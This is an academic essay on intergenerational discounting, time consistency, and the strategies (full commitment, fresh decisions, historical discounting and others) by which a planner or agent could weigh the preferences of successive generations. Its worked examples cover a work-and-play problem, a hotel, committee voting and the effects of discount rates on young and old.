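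Part of their proof needed correcting. They had claimed that a weighted sum is time consistent only if the planner updates the weights by the rule for full commitment. Wei Ma (2023), in a corrigendum in the same journal, gave a counterexample and pointed out that the claim holds if no two members have the same discount rate. Shared rates matter because if two members have the same rate and tastes, the planner can move weight between them without changing any ranking. The error does not affect the main argument, which only needs the rule to be sufficient for consistency.

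Millner and Heal base their objection to time invariance on a story about twins, Ada and Bertha. A planner divides an inheritance equally between them when they are sixty and returns ten years later. By then Ada has spent freely, while Bertha has saved. A time-invariant planner ignores the past, sees that their holdings are unequal, and gives some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair and suggest two reasons. Ada may still enjoy the memory of her spending, and the date of the inheritance is a natural point from which to count what each sister has had. A time-consistent planner could have divided the money once without revisiting the division.

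They also prove that the changing weights needed for consistency are less strange than they look. Suppose a planner adds up everything each sister gets from the inheritance onwards, discounted back to the date of the inheritance, and always gives the two totals equal weight. What the sisters have already consumed is the same under every option, so this planner makes the same choices as one who uses the changing weights. In terms of these totals, a time-invariant planner must give Ada's more and more weight over time. If Ada's discount factor is 0.5 per period and Bertha's is 0.9, Ada's total would count for 1.8 times as much as Bertha's after one period and about 357 times as much after ten.

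Families seem to behave more like the consistent planner. Millner and Heal cite a study of household spending by Adams and colleagues (2014), which supports changing weights and gives strong evidence against a single discount factor for the whole household. But both of Millner and Heal's reasons depend on the members of a household staying largely the same. Citizens of the oil nation born after the discovery do not remember what earlier citizens consumed, and the date of the discovery has no special meaning for them.

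Millner and Heal find time invariance plausible for such a succession of people, but only as a description. Past and future citizens have no voice when the living decide, so the living will probably follow their own opinions. Millner and Heal say explicitly that this does not show the living should do so. On their account, a purely ethical planner would add up the lifetime welfare of all past, present and future citizens and ignore what the living think later people are worth.

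Mogensen gives an ethical argument that later generations can reject an old plan without contradicting themselves. When one person believes something that another denies, neither is inconsistent, because the charge of inconsistency applies only to attitudes within a single outlook. A society made up of wholly different people at different times has no single outlook, since its later members have their own loyalties and preferences.

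Broome, whom Mogensen quotes, disagrees. A planner that always favours people near the present will foreseeably reverse its own rankings as time passes, and Broome considers such incoherence incompatible with rational agency. The disagreement is partly about whose rankings these are. A government or robot that serves different people over time is still one agent, but it need not be incoherent if it only represents its current principals. A lawyer who defends a position for one client and attacks it for the next has not changed her mind, because neither view was hers. Broome's charge is stronger against a planner whose valuations are supposed to be its own, such as one that ranks all generations.

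### Loss without inconsistency

Another objection to letting each generation decide afresh is that every generation can end up worse off, as when perpetual play leaves each with 1.00 instead of 3.00. This objection is separate from the charge of inconsistency, although the procrastinator is both inconsistent and badly off. Foresight stops generations from making plans that their successors will drop, but it does not stop them from playing every day. The loss therefore remains even if Mogensen is right that successive generations cannot be inconsistent with one another.

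A familiar argument against inconsistency, that other people can exploit it, also depends on loss. Suppose work is due to start today, and a seller offers each generation one more day's delay for a fee worth 0.10. A generation that expects work to start tomorrow values the delay at 0.20, so each one pays. Work never starts, and every generation ends up with 0.90, even before counting its successors' fees. The seller can exploit a series of different people this way as easily as one person who keeps changing his mind.

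The loss everyone suffers without a binding rule is a good reason to have one, but it doesn't justify giving the first generation control, because a rule of perpetual work would also avoid the loss. Full commitment adds one day of play, and the argument gives no reason why the first generation should be the one to enjoy it. The generation in charge should work because it cannot fairly expect its successors to show a restraint that it refuses to show itself. It is not returning a favor to its predecessors, since what it gains from the rule comes from its successors' restraint.

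The argument does not work for the hotel, because the third year's owners get 13.00 under full commitment and 13.50 under fresh decisions, so the plan is not for their own good. If they have a duty to expand, they owe it either to the owners who made the plan or to those who will inherit the hotel.

### The claims of the dead

The owners who made the plan may be dead by the time it matters. Epicurus argued that death cannot harm us, because once we are dead there is nobody left to harm. It seems to follow that ignoring the wishes of the dead cannot harm them either. The philosopher Joel Feinberg replied in *Harm to Others* (1984) that some interests outlast the people who have them. If a woman spends her life building a charity and her successors ruin it a week after her funeral, what she worked for has failed. On Feinberg's view, this harms the woman she was while alive.

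Not every preference creates such an interest. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined wanting a sick stranger to recover and then forgetting about it. If the stranger recovers, Parfit's own life hardly goes better. Much of what a generation wants for the distant future is probably closer to this wish than to a life's work. Under Pitis's strategies, the agent counts everything the first generation wanted from later days, whether or not that generation had begun a project that depended on it.

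Promises and investments create firmer claims, partly because many of the people who hold them are still alive. González-Ricoy, in *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*, notes that a credible government commitment to cutting emissions can persuade companies to cut theirs. If a later government drops the policy, these companies may lose what they spent. An agent's former principals may also be alive, as when a firm changes owners, and can then release the agent from a promise or accept compensation. The dead can do neither, so a promise to them is oddly harder to escape than one to the living, unless we suppose that it lapses once keeping it no longer serves any purpose they had.

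Unfinished projects give earlier generations a weaker claim on later ones than they seem to. Suppose two generations have each spent 1 on a dam, and a third would have to spend 1 more to complete it. If the finished dam is worth 5 to the third generation and its successors, they have enough reason to complete it whatever the dead wanted. If it is worth only 0.5, finishing it loses another 0.5, and the 2 already spent is gone either way. The claims of the dead therefore affect the decision only when the dam is not otherwise worth finishing. People do accept such losses, for example to complete a cathedral, but it is hard to see how the dead could have a right to impose large ones.

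Critics of earlier generations' claims to bind later ones usually appeal to self-government, better knowledge and changed circumstances. Better knowledge and changed circumstances are reasons to abandon old instructions, but not necessarily old aims. A committed agent already changes its plans when circumstances change, and if it applies its own probabilities, as Pitis suggests, the founders' factual mistakes do not bind anyone. Self-government is a deeper objection because it is a reason to reject old aims as well, even if the founders foresaw everything correctly. It matters most when those aims concern how living people run their own lives, and less when they protect somebody else.

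### Constitutions and independent offices

González-Ricoy distinguishes two kinds of institution that protect long-term aims. Constraining devices tie elected officials to rules that are hard to break, such as constitutional duties to future generations, trust funds, and earmarked taxes. Insulating devices transfer authority to unelected officials, such as central bankers, or to watchdogs that advise and monitor the government. Full commitment and N-step commitment resemble constraining devices, since they fix in advance whose preferences the agent follows. A planner who ranks all generations is more like an insulated official, because both have to judge what other people would want.

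Insulated officials can respond to new information more easily than a fixed rule can, but their independence does not guarantee that they care about the future. A strict mandate would help, but it would remove some of that flexibility. González-Ricoy reports survey experiments by Jacobs and Matthews in which insulating devices, unlike constraining ones, had no observable effect on support for long-term investments. Insulating devices are also easy to abolish. Israel created a commissioner for future generations in 2001, but the office lasted only one term. Hungary set up its equivalent in 2008 and downgraded it in 2012. González-Ricoy points out that such offices threaten later generations' self-government less because they are easy to abolish.

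Some deny that a constitution can bind later generations. Beckman, whom González-Ricoy quotes, argues that no law applies to future people unless they affirm it themselves. Gosseries replies that generations overlap, so younger citizens always need older ones to agree before they can reach the majority that an amendment requires. González-Ricoy adds that people who could change one clause only by overthrowing the whole constitution are not really free to change it. He compares them to a man who could escape an intrusive mother-in-law only by divorcing a wife he wants to stay married to.

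How long a two-thirds rule binds later generations depends on how much they agree. Suppose the founders all oppose a change, newcomers all want it, and newcomers replace 2% of the original electorate each year. Newcomers have a simple majority after 26 years and two thirds after 34, so the rule delays the change by eight years. But if only 60% of newcomers want the change, support never reaches two thirds, and the founders' choice stands forever. Under historical discounting, the founders' influence would fade no matter how divided their successors were.

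A constraint on one generation can also protect the next. Without one, the living may exhaust a mine or run up debts, limiting their successors more than most laws would. González-Ricoy therefore holds that existing institutions need justifying as much as new ones do. He argues that we owe equality to younger people already alive, but only a sufficient minimum to those not yet born. We can secure a minimum without guessing much about what unborn people will prefer, and they remain free to disagree with us about everything else. This duty would not require the hotel's third-year owners to expand unless the later owners would otherwise fall below the minimum.

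### Does a generation's discounting of its successors count?

The plans that earlier generations leave behind also reflect how much they discounted later people's welfare. Cowen (2001), in *What is the Correct Intergenerational Discount Rate?*, recalls an example from his earlier work with Parfit. In it, you learn at twenty-one that you will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted more dessert. Any constant positive rate would justify such a trade over a long enough period.

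Cowen argues that impatience does not justify discounting over the years before someone is born, because people who do not yet exist are not waiting for anything. But he shows that a planner who discounts only over the years when a person is alive will reverse its own rankings. In his example, old-age insurance brings 110 units of welfare in 2020 to someone already alive in 2000, and nuclear waste disposal brings 100 units in the same year to someone born in 2010. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the insurance is worth 61 units in 2000 and the disposal 74, so the planner prefers the disposal. Once both people are alive, the planner discounts both benefits over the same years and prefers the insurance.

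Cowen sees three possible responses to the inconsistency: discount over the years before birth as well, accept the inconsistency, or stop discounting welfare even within a life. He prefers the third. But in a later interview, which *Tyler Cowen's Philosophical Opus* quotes, he combines a positive discount rate within a life with a zero rate across generations.

Mogensen's point about successive people does not solve Cowen's problem, because the planner in the example applies one rule throughout. The planner could become consistent by discounting each benefit back to its recipient's birth, as Calvo and Obstfeld do, but consistency alone doesn't make discounting fair, and the result is hard to accept. If the insured person was born in 1960, the insurance is worth 19 and the disposal 74 at every date, so the planner always prefers the disposal's benefit of 100 to the insurance's benefit of 110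 in the same year.

Mogensen defends some discounting on a different ground. People may care more about their children than about remote descendants without thinking that those descendants matter less in themselves. Parfit had objected that special ties make no difference when we inflict grave harms, and that they cannot justify a constant discount rate. Mogensen rejects the claim about harm because most people would think it much worse to divert a runaway trolley onto their own child than onto a stranger.

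Mogensen accepts that the discount rate cannot be constant. Kinship adds to the concern we owe everyone, so a descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. At a constant 1.5% a year, one person now counts for as much as 1,710 people 500 years from now, and it would take extreme clan loyalty to put one relative before 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen suggests that the weight on future people should never fall below 1/500. Large future populations could still outweigh the present one, so discounting for kinship does not rule out great sacrifices for their sake.

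Another difficulty is that most future people will descend from strangers. Mogensen replies that this is true for each of us individually, but not for humanity acting together. Suppose three people are drowning, including one child from each of two mothers, and the mothers can save two of the three by working together. Together they have most reason to save their two children, although neither mother alone has any reason to prefer the other's child to the third person. Likewise, everyone now alive may together have reason to favour the next generation over later ones.

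If the discount rate falls this way, successive generations will disagree even if they all have the same attitude. Suppose each generation gives itself a weight of 1 and gives people n generations later a weight of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5ⁿ, where 0.1 is the weight it owes any stranger. Generation 0 then treats generations 9 and 10 almost equally, with weights of 0.102 and 0.101, while generation 9 gives itself a weight of 1 and its children 0.55. If generation 9 could give up 2 units so that generation 10 gained 3, generation 0 would want it to, but generation 9 would refuse.

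Generation 0 is the more impartial judge in this dispute because it is almost equally distant from both sides. This is a reason to let earlier generations make rules about how later ones treat each other, but it does not justify letting them decide how much they themselves should leave behind, since they have a stake in that decision. Mogensen also regards favouring one's own generation as permissible, not obligatory, and later generations need not keep honouring a permission that their predecessors had.

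In the work-and-play example, work beats play only because each generation discounts work less than play. If we reject discounting altogether and a generation counts its successors' days equally with its own, ten days of play are worth 5 and ten days of work 3. Perpetual play is then the best plan, and no generation loses anything by it. The complaint that procrastination harms everyone therefore holds only if a generation's discounting of later days deserves some weight.

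### How far ahead people think obligations reach

Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship*, ran five preregistered studies with 3,876 Americans recruited online. The title refers to a principle associated with the Haudenosaunee Confederacy, that people should consider how each decision will affect people seven generations from now. The researchers defined a generation as everyone born within a 25-year period. They asked 603 people how many future generations we should have in mind when making collective decisions, and 593 others how many the government should have in mind when it legislates. They separately analysed the roughly one in five respondents whose concern for others did not decline with distance in time. The table shows the average answers, with standard deviations in brackets.

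| Question | People whose concern declines | People whose concern does not decline |
|---|---|---|
| Collective decisions | 8.95 (17.31) | 18.85 (31.51) |
| Government decisions | 8.43 (17.12) | 14.12 (25.03) |

Nine generations is 225 years, by which time an annual discount factor of 0.97 would reduce the weight given to people to about 0.1%. But the standard deviations are nearly twice the averages, so a few very large answers probably pull the averages up. The question also began by telling participants that most people share an obligation to protect the world for future generations.

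In another of the studies, 1,029 people rated their concern for each of the next 50 generations from 0 to 3. Some first imagined picking up broken glass on a hiking trail and reflected on arguments about duties to future people. Among those who did not do this exercise and whose concern declined with time, the average rating stayed at 1 or above for seven generations. The eighth generation averaged 0.92, so seven is hardly a sharp limit. The exercise raised concern for later generations. This suggests that a short intervention can shift these attitudes, which is a reason not to fix them permanently in an agent. The studies covered only what people owe to their successors, not whether successors owe any obedience in return.

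### What each strategy assumes

The five strategies rest on different answers to these questions.

| Strategy | Is changing course a fault? | How long do past preferences count? | Whose discounting of later people counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | Yes | For ever, but only the first generation's | The first generation's |
| Fresh decisions | No | Not at all | The present generation's |
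| One ranking | Yes, for the planner | For ever, or not at all in Feng and Ke's version | Every generation's, according to its weight |
| N-step commitment | Only within a block | Until the next reset | That of the generation that opened the block |
| Historical discounting | Only if the change is abrupt | With declining force | That of past and present generations |

The arguments about the dead do not support any single schedule for their influence. A thirty-year bond binds in full for thirty years and then not at all, which fits a fixed block of years better than a gradual decline, but attachment to what one's grandparents built may well fade gradually. Historical discounting applies the same retention factor to everything an earlier generation wanted, so a designer who sets it high to keep old promises will also preserve tastes that nobody promised to respect.

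## How fairness between generations is measured

The five strategies can also be judged by how well each generation does under them. The table gives results for the work-and-play example when preferences never change. Each generation counts from its own day, and the planner with one ranking gives each generation 5% less weight than the one before.

| Strategy | Generation 0 | Worst-off generation | Average of the first ten | Long-run average |
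|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | 3.20 | 3.00 | 3.02 | 3.00 |
| Fresh decisions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One ranking | 3.06 | 3.00 | 3.04 | 3.00 |
| N-step commitment, 10 days | 3.04 | 2.73 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| N-step commitment, 33 days | 3.19 | 2.83 | 3.00 | 2.94 |
| Historical discounting, η of 0.9 or more | 3.20 | 3.00 | 3.02 | 3.00 |

The best strategy depends on which measure is used. Generation 0 does better with 33-day blocks than with one ranking, but the worst-off generation does worse. One ranking has the highest average over the first ten generations, because its two extra days of play help generations 1 and 2 more than they hurt generation 0. Those gains shrink to nothing in the long-run average, where three strategies tie. Judged only by equality, fresh decisions come first, because every generation gets exactly 1.00.

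Historical discounting with a high retention factor η gives the same table row as full commitment. The two differ only if preferences change or η is lower. When η is 0.63, historical discounting matches the row for one ranking, and at 0.60 or below it matches the row for fresh decisions.

The Pareto principle can rule out some strategies without comparing one generation's gains with another's. Every generation prefers perpetual work to fresh decisions and to N-step commitment with blocks of eight days or fewer. Historical discounting, which Pitis describes as Pareto efficient, is not efficient here when η is 0.60 or below, because every generation would then prefer perpetual work. Choosing between full commitment and one ranking requires weighing one generation's loss against another's gain, because generation 0 prefers the first and generation 1 the second.

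### Putting utilities on one scale

The numbers in the table depend on the values assigned to play and work. If a day of play is worth 1.0 instead of 0.5, the first generation's best plan changes from playing once before working to playing three times. With play worth 1.0, playing three times before working is worth 3.94, and playing once is worth 3.70. Nothing in the example shows that 0.5 is the right figure, which is a judgement about how much play matters relative to work.

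Comparing generations also requires a judgement about how to scale their values. Suppose generation 3 reports its values on a scale twice as large as everyone else's. Its own best plan stays the same, because doubling every value does not change their order. But the planner with one ranking, which previously valued play on day 3 at 0.84 and work at 0.95, now values them at 1.26 and 1.21, so it plays for a fourth day.

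Historical discounting also depends on the scale each generation uses to report its weights. With η = 0.92, the agent plays once and then works. If every generation after the first doubles the weights it reports, the agent plays twice, although nobody's preferences have changed. Full commitment, N-step commitment and fresh decisions avoid this problem because each follows one generation's valuation at a time. Their designers still need a common scale to judge whether the results are fair.

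Different measures also require different comparisons between generations. Finding the plan with the highest average requires comparing one generation's gains with another's, but not knowing which generation is better off to begin with. Finding the worst-off generation requires comparing how well off the generations are as well. Adding 1 to generation 5's value under every plan would never change which plan has the highest average, but it could change which generation is worst off.

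One could rescale each generation's values so that its worst possible plan scores 0 and its best scores 1. This removes the effect of arbitrary units, but it treats a generation that values its best and worst plans almost equally as if it had as much at stake as one facing ruin. Rescaling is therefore also a contestable judgement.

### Choosing the common discount factor

Historical discounting also depends on the common discount factor, γΣ. Pitis suggests three ways to set it, without choosing between them:

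- use the highest individual discount factor, which is 0.9 in the example;
- rescale the weights at every step so that they sum to one;
- ask how someone behind a veil of ignorance would compare prospects that follow different histories.

He calls this a normative question and warns researchers against "accepting a solution just because it seems to work", but he has to assume an answer in his own numerical example.

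The value of γΣ affects how much retention (η) the agent needs to stop playing. In the work-and-play example, η must be more than two thirds of γΣ, so the threshold is 0.60 if γΣ is 0.9 and 0.67 if γΣ is 1. An agent with η = 0.63 therefore plays three times if γΣ is 0.9 and forever if γΣ is 1.

If the weights sum to one, γΣ is again the weighted average of the two discount factors, starting at 0.70. With η = 0.5 it rises towards 0.75, so the agent fails to stop playing, but any higher retention is enough to make it stop.

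*Random Discounting and Assessment of Intertemporal Projects* (Ma, 2025) offers some support for averaging. It studies people who are unsure of their own discount factors and shows that, under the Pareto condition, a planner's factor for each date must be a weighted average of theirs for that date. With known factors of 0.5 and 0.9 and equal weights, the planner's one-period factor starts at 0.70 and then rises to 0.757, the same sequence that full commitment produces when its weights sum to one.

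*Decreasing Impatience* (2021) instead argues from axioms for the geometric average, which is 0.67 for these two factors and does not drift upwards. One axiom is that a comparison between rewards on two dates should depend only on how people discount those dates. The argument concerns single rewards on particular dates, and the average works less well for longer streams. For example, both people want the earlier change of +47, −140 and +100 units, but its value under the average is negative (47 − 94 + 45 = −2).

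A low common factor can also keep the influence of past generations from fading. If γΣ is 0.67 and η is 0.9, the inherited weight on work grows by 21% a day before the agent adds any weight from the current generation. The founders then permanently keep about two thirds of the total weight on work, and each newcomer's share shrinks towards zero. To avoid this, a designer who holds γΣ constant must keep it above η times the highest individual factor.

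This is a practical reason to use the highest factor itself. Heal and Millner give another by showing that any single representative who reproduces a group's efficient plan must eventually discount at the rate of the group's most patient member. But unlike historical discounting, their planner never gives later generations a new say.

The veil of ignorance does not settle the value of γΣ either. Suppose someone behind the veil thinks that starting perpetual work on day 1, after a day of play, is as good as starting it on day 0. Under full commitment, the combined value of perpetual work is 3.00 on day 0 and 2.70/γΣ on day 1, so γΣ must be 0.9. For perpetual play, the values are 1.00 and 0.50/γΣ, so the same judgment requires γΣ to be 0.5. Nobody can consistently hold both views, for the same reason that constant weights fail when discount factors differ. The person behind the veil has to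 decide which comparison matters, and Pitis's axioms do not determine that choice.

### Reasons to misreport patience

So far the agent has known its principals' discount factors. If it has to ask them, they may gain by lying. In the hotel example, Alice's true factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Full commitment makes the agent wait two years, but Alice would rather expand at once.

Suppose Alice claims a factor of 0.85. The agent then calculates that each year's delay lowers her value by 1.95, when the true figure is 0.67. Since Bob gains only 1.67 from a delay, the agent expands immediately. Alice's true value rises from 9.89 to 11.00 and Bob's falls from 4.22 to 2.00. If Bob expects this, he can claim a factor of 0.2, which makes the agent wait one year and raises his value to 3.67. Both now have a reason to exaggerate, in opposite directions, and the agent maximises a total calculated from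 their false claims.

Historical discounting also gives generations a reason to overstate their patience, because the declared factor determines how much of an objective's weight remains after each step. With η and γΣ both at 0.9, raising the declared factor for work from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the long-run weight on work. A generation that wants its successors to work harder can therefore increase its influence over them by claiming to be more patient than it is.

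People can misreport weights too. In the long run, the same agent gives play a weight of 0.2 and works every day. A generation that reported a weight of 6 on play instead of 1 would raise the agent's weight to 0.7 and get its day of play. If every generation did this, the agent would play forever. Requiring each generation's weights to add up to 2 would stop any single generation from getting its day of play this way. Even if it put all its weight on play, the agent's weights would be 0.3 on play and 0.9 on work.

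Nobody appears to have published an analysis of false reports under Pitis's rules, but related work suggests how much they could matter. *Discounting by committee* (Millner and Heal, 2018) studies a series of committees that manage a public asset. Each committee controls spending only while it sits, and its members disagree about the discount rate. If utility is logarithmic and each committee adds up its members' valuations with equal weights, it spends the asset at a rate equal to the harmonic mean of their discount rates.

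Suppose a committee's three members have rates of 1%, 2% and 4%. The harmonic mean is 3/(1/1 + 1/2 + 1/4) = 1.71%. The second member wants the committee to spend at 2% and can get exactly that by claiming 4%. The first can get 1% by claiming 0.44%. The third wants 4% but cannot raise the result above 2%, however high a rate they claim. This way of combining rates gives patient members more room to manipulate the outcome than it gives impatient ones.

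Voting does better here. Millner and Heal show that if committees vote on spending, they choose the median member's preferred plan. The first and third members cannot bring the median of 2% closer to their own rates by exaggerating, and the second has no reason to try. Millner and Heal also prove that a majority always prefers the result of voting to the result of adding up valuations, whatever weights the committee uses. With survey data on economists' recommended rates, voting often does better even when judged by the committees' own weighted sums of valuations. The drawback is that the median does not reflect how strongly the other members disagree with it.

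*Temporal Elections* (2024) examines a simpler problem without discount factors, in which voters approve projects at each of many time steps. Choosing the project with the most approvals at each step is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. A false vote can only make that step's result worse for the voter, and it doesn't affect the other steps. This method resembles making a fresh decision at each step, which suggests that people have more to gain from misreporting when an agent carries today's reported preferences into later decisions.

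### A low discount rate does not always favour the young

*The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate* (Eden, 2023) shows that, under standard assumptions, a principal's concern for younger people can be read from its discount rate alone, so a society that gives more weight to the future must give less weight to the elderly. A young person can save a unit of income and have more than one unit when old. If society discounts the future by less than the return on saving, it values that later amount more than a unit given to an old person today, so it should favour the young person now.

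Buhai (2026), in *When Does Social Discounting Favor the Young?*, argues that this holds only when the young and old people are otherwise comparable. People of the same age differ in wealth, earnings and access to credit, so a unit of income helps some more than others. He gives an example with one old person and two young ones:

| Person | Social value of one more unit | Private value of that unit | Social value per unit of private value |
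|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| First young person | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Second young person | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Whether society favours the young over the old depends on which young person is meant and on the unit of measurement. When favour is measured in income, society favours the first young person over the old one, and the old one over the second young person. Both rankings reverse when it is measured per unit of private value.

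Buhai also calibrated a model economy with an interest rate of 3.44% and compared people aged 25 to 34 with people aged 45 to 54. He matched individuals who had the same earnings prospects and gained equally from extra income. With one choice of common scale for the matched groups, the younger group's average weight is about 1.9 times the older group's at a social discount rate of zero, 1.3 times at 2% and 1.08 times at 3%. It is slightly below the older group's at 3.44% and about 11% below at 4%.

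A lower rate helps the young in all these results, but only because Buhai fixed the scale. His matches link 72,171 possible situations into 3,737 clusters, with no chain of comparisons between clusters. If the clusters' scales can vary freely, the model does not show which age group society favours at any of the five rates. At 3.44%, letting the scales vary by a third of one per cent is enough to leave this undetermined. Taken alone, the largest cluster containing both age groups slightly favours the young at that rate.

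These results come from one model in a recent preprint, and the differences at 3.44% are tiny. The general point is more secure and also applies to γΣ. Pitis's principals compare only courses that share a history, so each history is like a separate cluster. The common discount factor adds an exchange rate between histories that the principals' preferences do not contain.

The point also limits what we can conclude from the earlier calculation that, with pure time preference at 3% a year, people over fifty count for about twice as much as their children. That calculation weighs lifetime welfare directly, but a policy distributes money or services, so its effect on the young also depends on how much each person needs them.

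### When harm builds up over time

The table's measures add up each generation's daily rewards, which can miss harms that depend on how much a person has already suffered. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three workers who share three tasks involving toxic substances. A large dose in one day can harm a worker, and so can many small doses over a month or over years.

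They trained agents to assign the tasks over 30-day months, with a daily danger level of about 25 units per worker and a monthly one of about 400. The least skilled worker absorbs far more than the others, about 56 units a day on the most toxic task compared with 17.5 for the most skilled. Each way of measuring harm produced a different schedule:

| Harm the agent considered | Schedule it learned |
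|---|---|
| Each day's dose | Workers mostly stay on the tasks that match their skills |
| Each month's total | Workers rotate, with totals near 400 but some days above the daily limit |
| Average total over many months | The two skilled workers rotate safely and the third takes a harmful load |
| All three together | The third worker does the most toxic task even more often |

The daily measure does not capture a danger that builds up over time, because 17.5 units a day is safe by itself but adds up to 525 over a month. Considering all three timescales gave the least skilled worker the worst schedule, although it should be more protective. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the agent could do well on some measures while neglecting others, and conclude that the employer needs more staff or better protection.

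The way the agent added up harm probably contributed. At each timescale it summed the three workers' scores, and a worker's score hardly falls once the dose is well above the danger level. Once one worker's dose was that high, the agent lost little by giving that worker more. A measure based on the worst-off worker would not have allowed this trade. The experiment used one artificial problem, three training runs per method and no discounting, so it does not test any of the five strategies. But if each generation leaves some pollution behind, a planner who checks only each generation's own emissions could repeat the mistake made with the daily measure.

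### Evidence for choosing η or N

Some of the questions a designer faces are factual. Repeated surveys could show how quickly principals' preferences change and whether the changes last. Records of past decisions could show how often the agent misestimates rewards and discount factors, and so how much margin for error to build into η. Simulations could test many possible preferences at once, including cases where actions cannot be undone or principals lie.

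Surveys can also show more agreement than the theoretical disputes suggest. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed experts on the discount rate governments should use. The experts disagreed about the method and the best figure, but more than three quarters found the median recommendation of 2% acceptable. An agent's designers might likewise find a retention factor that most principals could accept for different reasons. Their acceptance would help make the choice legitimate, but it would not make it correct, and principals who are not yet born cannot take part.

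Evidence of how people choose for others, such as Jackson and Yariv's experiment, can show that a rule conflicts with many people's choices, but not whether those people are right.

The 33-day block in N-step commitment followed from a decision that the first generation may lose at most 0.01, and no measurement can show that 0.01 is a fairer limit than 0.1. The choice of η raises the same problem. When tastes change over ten days, raising η from 0.90 to 0.95 gives generation 0 another 0.06, while generation 10 loses about 0.11. Better data could make both figures more precise, but someone would still have to decide whether generation 0's gain justifies generation 10's loss.
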